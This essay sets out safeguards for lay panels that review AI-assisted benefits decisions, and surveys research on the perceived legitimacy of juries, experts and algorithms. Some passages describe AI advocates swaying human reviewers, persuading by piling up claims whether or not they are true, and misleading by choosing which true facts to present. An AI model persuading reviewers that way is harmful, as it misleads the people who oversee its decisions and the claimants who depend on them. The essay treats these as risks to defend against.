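The simplest safeguard is for members to write down their view of the file before they see the AI's score and the reasons for it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. People who had reached a correct judgement before seeing wrong AI advice kept their answer 80% of the time. The drawback was that people who had started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice only 34% of the time.

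This trade-off is reasonable for a benefits panel. Stubborn members would send back some claims that the agency had correctly refused, which takes an official an hour or two of reading. Members who gave in too easily would leave people without money they were entitled to.

Berger and colleagues recommend going further and treating the AI as an independent voter. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, the decision stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. This method did better than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, and people who never saw the AI's answer did best. A review panel exists to catch those errors, so it should not use this method.

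A first vote may also give much less protection against an advocate than against a bare recommendation. The participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had all committed to an answer before they met the lone AI advocate, yet those who were right still changed their minds about half the time when the advocate was wrong. The two studies used different questions, so the gap between 80% and 49% is only suggestive. *AI Watchdog* reports that three methods of making people think before they saw an AI's recommendation did not reduce bias in 373 people's judgements of the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. A first vote takes little effort and is worth having, but panels also need other defences.

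### An equally equipped challenger

The gains from hearing two AI advocates came in experiments with evenly matched opponents. Rahman and colleagues used the same model on both sides, as did Carro and colleagues. If the agency's official has a chatbot and the claimant's advocate does not, the hearing starts to resemble the experiments with a lone advocate. Coaching did not help world-class debaters, which suggests that extra training would not make up for the lack of a chatbot.

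A chatbot could help the challenger prepare for the hearing. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI models and two commercial reviewing tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best single system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93 because they caught different errors, so a panel's office should give the challenger more than one system.

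The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper. A chatbot that read only what the benefits system had read would have the same trouble noticing that the consultant's letter was missing. The claimant knows she sent it, so however good the software becomes, somebody should ask her for a list of everything she submitted and compare it with the system's log. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because a panel would soon stop paying attention to an advocate raising many doubtful objections to every refusal.

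The office should also choose the challenger's chatbot carefully. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides of a contest use the most capable AI, influence may pass to the companies that supply it, because they can decide what their models will and will not argue. Someone challenging a benefits system, for example, should not have to rely on a model from the company that built the system.

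Limiting how much each side can say may work as well as equipping both sides equally. The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared once the researchers capped its speed and the length of its messages. A panel could allow each side three pages in advance and 15 minutes at the hearing, and let members ask for more on any point. Nobody appears to have tried this in a spoken hearing, but a human official could not recite 37 claims at an AI's pace. The written defence is probably the greater risk, and a page limit deals with that directly.

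### Rules about truth and order

Rules about what the agency's chatbot may do could also help. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to spread conspiracy theories. An agency could make this instruction a condition of using a chatbot, and the panel's office could inspect the records to check compliance. The chatbot could still mislead by choosing which true facts to present.

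The same experiments showed that a later correction could undo the damage, which is a reason to let the claimant's side speak last. Speaking last is an advantage. Carro and colleagues had both sides in their debates argue simultaneously, after earlier evidence that the verdict of an AI judge or a reader can lean towards whoever speaks second. A panel that wanted strict neutrality could have both sides submit their closing statements at the same time. But the agency has the official record, the software and usually the larger budget, so giving the claimant the last word seems fair.

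A warning might also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports giving people a short lesson on AI persuasion before they talk to an AI. The office could easily fit one into Monday's training. The lesson should cover the finding that making more claims is more persuasive, whether or not the claims are true, because members can watch for this.

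### Original records instead of summaries

Giving members the medical letters removes the risk of a slanted summary, at least for those who read them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whereas links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. But *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that few people in earlier experiments opened the sources. Members who hear three cases a day will be tempted to skip the letters too, particularly if the file begins with a neat summary.

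The panel's office could replace the summary with a plain list of documents that gives their dates and authors but doesn't describe their contents. In the disability case, a list with two medical entries would lead someone to ask why the reasons mention only one. The list must cover what the claimant sent as well as what the system processed, or it will omit whatever the system missed. Members would need some guide to a file of several hundred pages, so each side could mark the ten pages it considers most important. Members would then at least know that the selection was partisan.

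Reading originals takes time that a panel may not have. If a member needs an extra 40 minutes for each file, twelve cases add eight hours to the week, and the panel would have to hear roughly nine instead. Hearing fewer cases is easier to accept in appeals, where one person's income is at stake, than in random checks of the whole system.

### Test cases with known answers

The old files with known errors, planted to keep members alert, could also show whether these safeguards work. Airport security has long used a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposed that organisations secretly add mistakes to the AI assistance their staff receive and see who notices.

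Experiments suggest that planted cases help people find rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people who miss about 10% of common targets in laboratory searches can miss 30% to 40% when the targets become rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. When the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit was greater for the letter the researchers planted more often.

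Reading a benefits file is very different from looking for the letter T, but the lesson plausibly applies here too. If every planted file contains an unread scan, members will become good at spotting unread scans and may overlook a confident explanation that contradicts the medical evidence. The office would need to plant several kinds of fault, including misleading reasons and summaries that leave out a key document.

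The files also have to look genuine. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some planted images as artificial, and that others show weapons in places too obvious for a terrorist to choose. Old cases in which a court or the agency later corrected the decision would be more convincing than invented ones. Members should not receive planted mistakes in a live appeal, because missing one would harm the claimant.

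The same method can measure persuasion. The office could take one closed case in which the refusal was wrong and give it to all 231 members of 21 panels in the same week. A randomly chosen half would see the AI's reasons, and everyone would vote privately before any discussion. If the reasons cut accuracy from 60% to 40%, a test of that size would almost certainly detect it, since chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time. The result would apply only to that case, so the office would have to repeat the test with others, and again whenever the supplier changed the model that writes the reasons.

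## Do people accept the decisions of lay panels?

A panel can judge cases well and still fail if people refuse to accept its verdicts. Claimants who distrust it will take every lost appeal to court, officials will carry out its orders slowly, and a legislature that wants to abolish it will meet little resistance. But a panel must also be accurate, however widely it is accepted. Outsiders can seldom check a verdict against the case file, so a popular panel may be wrong quite often without anyone noticing.

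Researchers call this acceptance perceived legitimacy, meaning that people treat a body as the proper one to decide, even when they dislike its decisions. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) measured it with five statements, most of them adapted from research on high courts. Participants rated how far they were satisfied with how a process had handled a decision, trusted the process, and believed that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should have the authority to decide. Each answer scored from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 5 to 25.

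### User juries on Facebook

Pan and colleagues showed 93 American Facebook users four real posts each, nearly all chosen because people disagreed sharply about whether they should stay up. For each post, the researchers randomly chose a decision to remove it or leave it up, and attributed that decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions were invented.

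The expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury, which the researchers had expected to come first, and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. The jury's score did not differ measurably from the algorithm's or the contractor's. Agreement with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. The score rose by about 7.4 points from one end of the agreement scale to the other, more than four times the gap between experts and jury.

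Participants' comments suggest why the jury did badly. Of the 24 people who trusted it least, 13 feared that members would apply their own beliefs, and nine thought random selection was not enough of a safeguard. One objected that jurors "could be just about anybody". Bagg sees this as the attraction of a lottery, because nobody knows in advance whom to influence. Yet only one of the 16 people who considered the jury the most impartial process mentioned its independence from Facebook. A quarter of participants thought contractors would follow the company's agenda, so people did worry about capture, but they gave the lottery little credit for preventing it. A standing panel's office would probably have to explain this advantage to the public.

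### Lay juries rated as highly as experts

Lay juries did better in a much larger experiment. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, surveyed 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023. Each participant used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 20 hypothetical juries that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. The researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with the jury's decision, so the ratings show how willing people are to accept an unwelcome result.

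| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, after discussion | 4.33 |
| Nationally representative lay jury of 30, tested, after discussion | 4.21 |
| Experts in the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced lay jury of 30, tested, after discussion | 4.15 |
| Politically balanced lay jury of three | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury of three | 3.45 |
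| Jury of three social media users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The juries of three in the table had passed no test and voted without talking to each other. Enlarging a lay jury to 30 members raised its rating, but going up to 3,000 raised it no further. Requiring members to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning also helped, and letting them discuss the content helped in most cases. With all three improvements, the representative and balanced juries were rated as highly as experts who did not confer, though experts who did confer were still rated slightly higher. However, when participants had to choose between two juries, they picked the best lay juries about as often (67% to 68% of the time) as experts who conferred (66%).

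Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above basic lay juries. With the improvements, Republicans preferred the best lay juries to experts who conferred. Democrats still preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally, at 4.01 and 3.98. The parties differed much less over lay juries than over experts. That may matter to a benefits agency, whose reviewers have to keep their authority when the government changes.

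The algorithm scored barely higher than the coin. Even three untested social media users scored slightly higher than the algorithm, whereas Pan and colleagues had found no difference between a jury and an algorithm. The two results are compatible because the larger study's gap of 0.18 points would be about 0.6 points on Pan and colleagues' scale, which is too small to detect reliably with 93 participants.

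Neither study tested a panel of 11. A standing panel would at least have the benefit of discussing every case.

### Losing an appeal

Agreement with the outcome also mattered most in *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. It compared decisions by algorithms, human moderators, government agencies and civil society organisations, but not lay juries. Who decided and whether users could contest the decision had little direct effect, but combinations of features mattered more. Users saw algorithmic decisions as most legitimate when they could contest them and agreed with them. Perceived legitimacy dropped significantly when users could contest a decision but disliked it.

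This is awkward for a panel that only hears challenges. In the invented agency, 76% of appeals concern correct refusals, so most claimants ought to lose. If claimants judge the panel by its verdicts, most will think poorly of it however well it works, and it could become more popular by accepting weak claims. The office should not treat overall satisfaction as a measure of quality. It could ask claimants to rate the hearing before they learn the verdict and again afterwards, which would separate their opinion of the procedure from their disappointment at losing.

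The participants in these experiments were onlookers. The warehouse worker stands to lose income she needs, so the verdict might affect her opinion of the panel even more. But she would also have spoken to the people deciding her case, and Pan and colleagues cite research in which people felt a procedure was fairer, whatever the result, when they had a chance to express their views. So there is reason to hope that claimants who get a hearing would accept the verdict more readily than the online experiments suggest, particularly if the panel explains it to them in plain language.

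### Does serving build trust?

Lay participation might also increase acceptance by raising trust among the people who serve. Pennington and Dolliver (2022), in *Understanding the effects of jury service on jurors' trust in courts*, surveyed jurors at one courthouse in the south-eastern United States before and after their service. Among 131 who had deliberated in criminal cases, average trust in the local courts rose from 4.17 to 4.88 on a seven-point scale. Good deliberations and satisfaction with the experience were especially strong predictors of a rise. The paper's statistics need some caution, because the reported standard deviations are impossibly large for a scale from 1 to 7.

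National surveys find a similar pattern. *To Know Courts Is to Love Them?* (Patterson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2025, Americans who had served on a jury in the previous five years rated their state's courts about nine percentage points more legitimate than other people did. They also trusted courts more and thought better of judges. The comparison controlled for age, education, income, party and other traits, but people who already respect courts may be more likely to answer a summons, so jury service may not have caused the whole difference. The gap between people with the least and most civic knowledge was even larger, at 14 points.

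YouGov (2024) surveyed 7,989 adults in Britain. If accused of a crime, 54% would want a jury to decide whether they were guilty and 24% would want a judge. Among people who had served on a jury that reached a verdict, 67% would choose a jury, even though one in ten of them thought their own jury had got it wrong. Of these former jurors, 60% came away feeling positive about the justice system and 10% negative.

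Review panels could not become widely accepted through service alone, because too few people would serve on them. Even if panels heard every appeal in the invented agency, only about 0.2% of a country's 50 million adults would have served after ten years, and the rest would know the panels only by reputation, if at all.

*Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) tested a working online jury, and its results also suggest that serving on a jury is a different experience from living with its decisions. Some participants served as jurors on political posts, while others spent two weeks reading the results. The jurors generally thought the system was fair, although conservatives considered it less legitimate than liberals did. The readers did not object to the jury's choices, but their opinion of the content was much the same as that of people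 whose posts came through Reddit's appointed moderators.

### Who should review benefits, bail and medical decisions?

Recent surveys show strong demand for human involvement in AI decisions but show little about whether people would prefer a caseworker, a judge or a lay panel. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, priority for a medical procedure, loans, hiring or college admission. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). WDBO's *Hate AI support?* adds that this demand was consistent across party lines.

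Other surveys ask whether people want a say in how AI is used, which is a question more for an assembly than for a review panel. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) reports that many people want more of a say over AI in their healthcare. In a British survey described by TechRound, 52% wanted public involvement before AI enters public services, and only 20% would leave the decision to technical specialists. People who want a say in whether a hospital buys an AI system may still prefer to have a doctor, rather than a lay panel, check their own priority score.

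Experiments on hiring are more directly relevant to review. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) showed participants pairs of hiring processes and asked them to choose one from each pair. The processes differed in several features, including whether a human would review a rejection, but the study did not vary who that reviewer would be.

The preference for experts over lay people in the Facebook experiments therefore may not carry over. Britons preferred a jury to a judge by more than two to one, but they were thinking about a familiar institution and a criminal charge. A disability claim resembles both settings, since it depends partly on medical knowledge and partly on whether to believe someone. A pilot could settle the matter by randomly assigning appeals to a lay panel or to trained officials and comparing what the losing claimants thought of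 each. In Japan, Prosecutorial Review Commissions of 11 citizens, drawn from the electoral register for six months, review prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges. A survey of crime victims whose cases they had reviewed would show how the people affected regard a body much like a standing panel.

### The price of acceptance

The features that raised the ratings of lay juries would make a review panel slower, more expensive or less random. Making the panel larger would add the most expense. At €100 a day, paying 30 members would cost €1,250 per case, nearly three times as much as paying 11. If each member spoke for three minutes, one round of discussion would take an hour and a half instead of 33 minutes. Even on Taobao, where jurors did not talk, cases took far longer when a verdict needed more votes.

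Larger panels are not only more popular but also more likely to include members of small groups. A plain lottery for 30 seats would leave out a group that makes up a tenth of the population only 4% of the time, far less often than a lottery for 11. The extra members are hard to justify for a dispute over one unread letter, but they make more sense when a verdict affects thousands of files. For those cases, three ordinary panels could sit together, giving 33 members without extra recruitment.

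Knowledge tests interfere with random selection. Suppose a third of adults have a degree, and that 80% of them would pass a qualifying test, compared with 50% of everyone else. The office would have to test about 917 people to fill 550 places, and graduates would take 44% of those places. The panel would look more competent but be less representative of the public, and it would probably lose many people who know what it is like to depend on a benefit. Whoever wrote the test would also gain some influence over who served.

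A test at the end of Monday's training would do less damage. Members who failed could go through the rules again with a clerk and retake it, so nearly everyone should pass. The office could then truthfully tell claimants that every member had shown they understood the benefit rules. Nobody knows whether the public would value such a test as much as one that keeps people out.

Pan and colleagues also suggest public reputation systems for jurors, ranging from published reasons to numerical ratings by their peers. These would partly answer the objection that nobody can hold people chosen by lot accountable. Published reasons suit a review panel well, since a court needs them anyway. Rating named members would be a mistake, because a deployer could use the ratings to decide which members to win over and which to attack.
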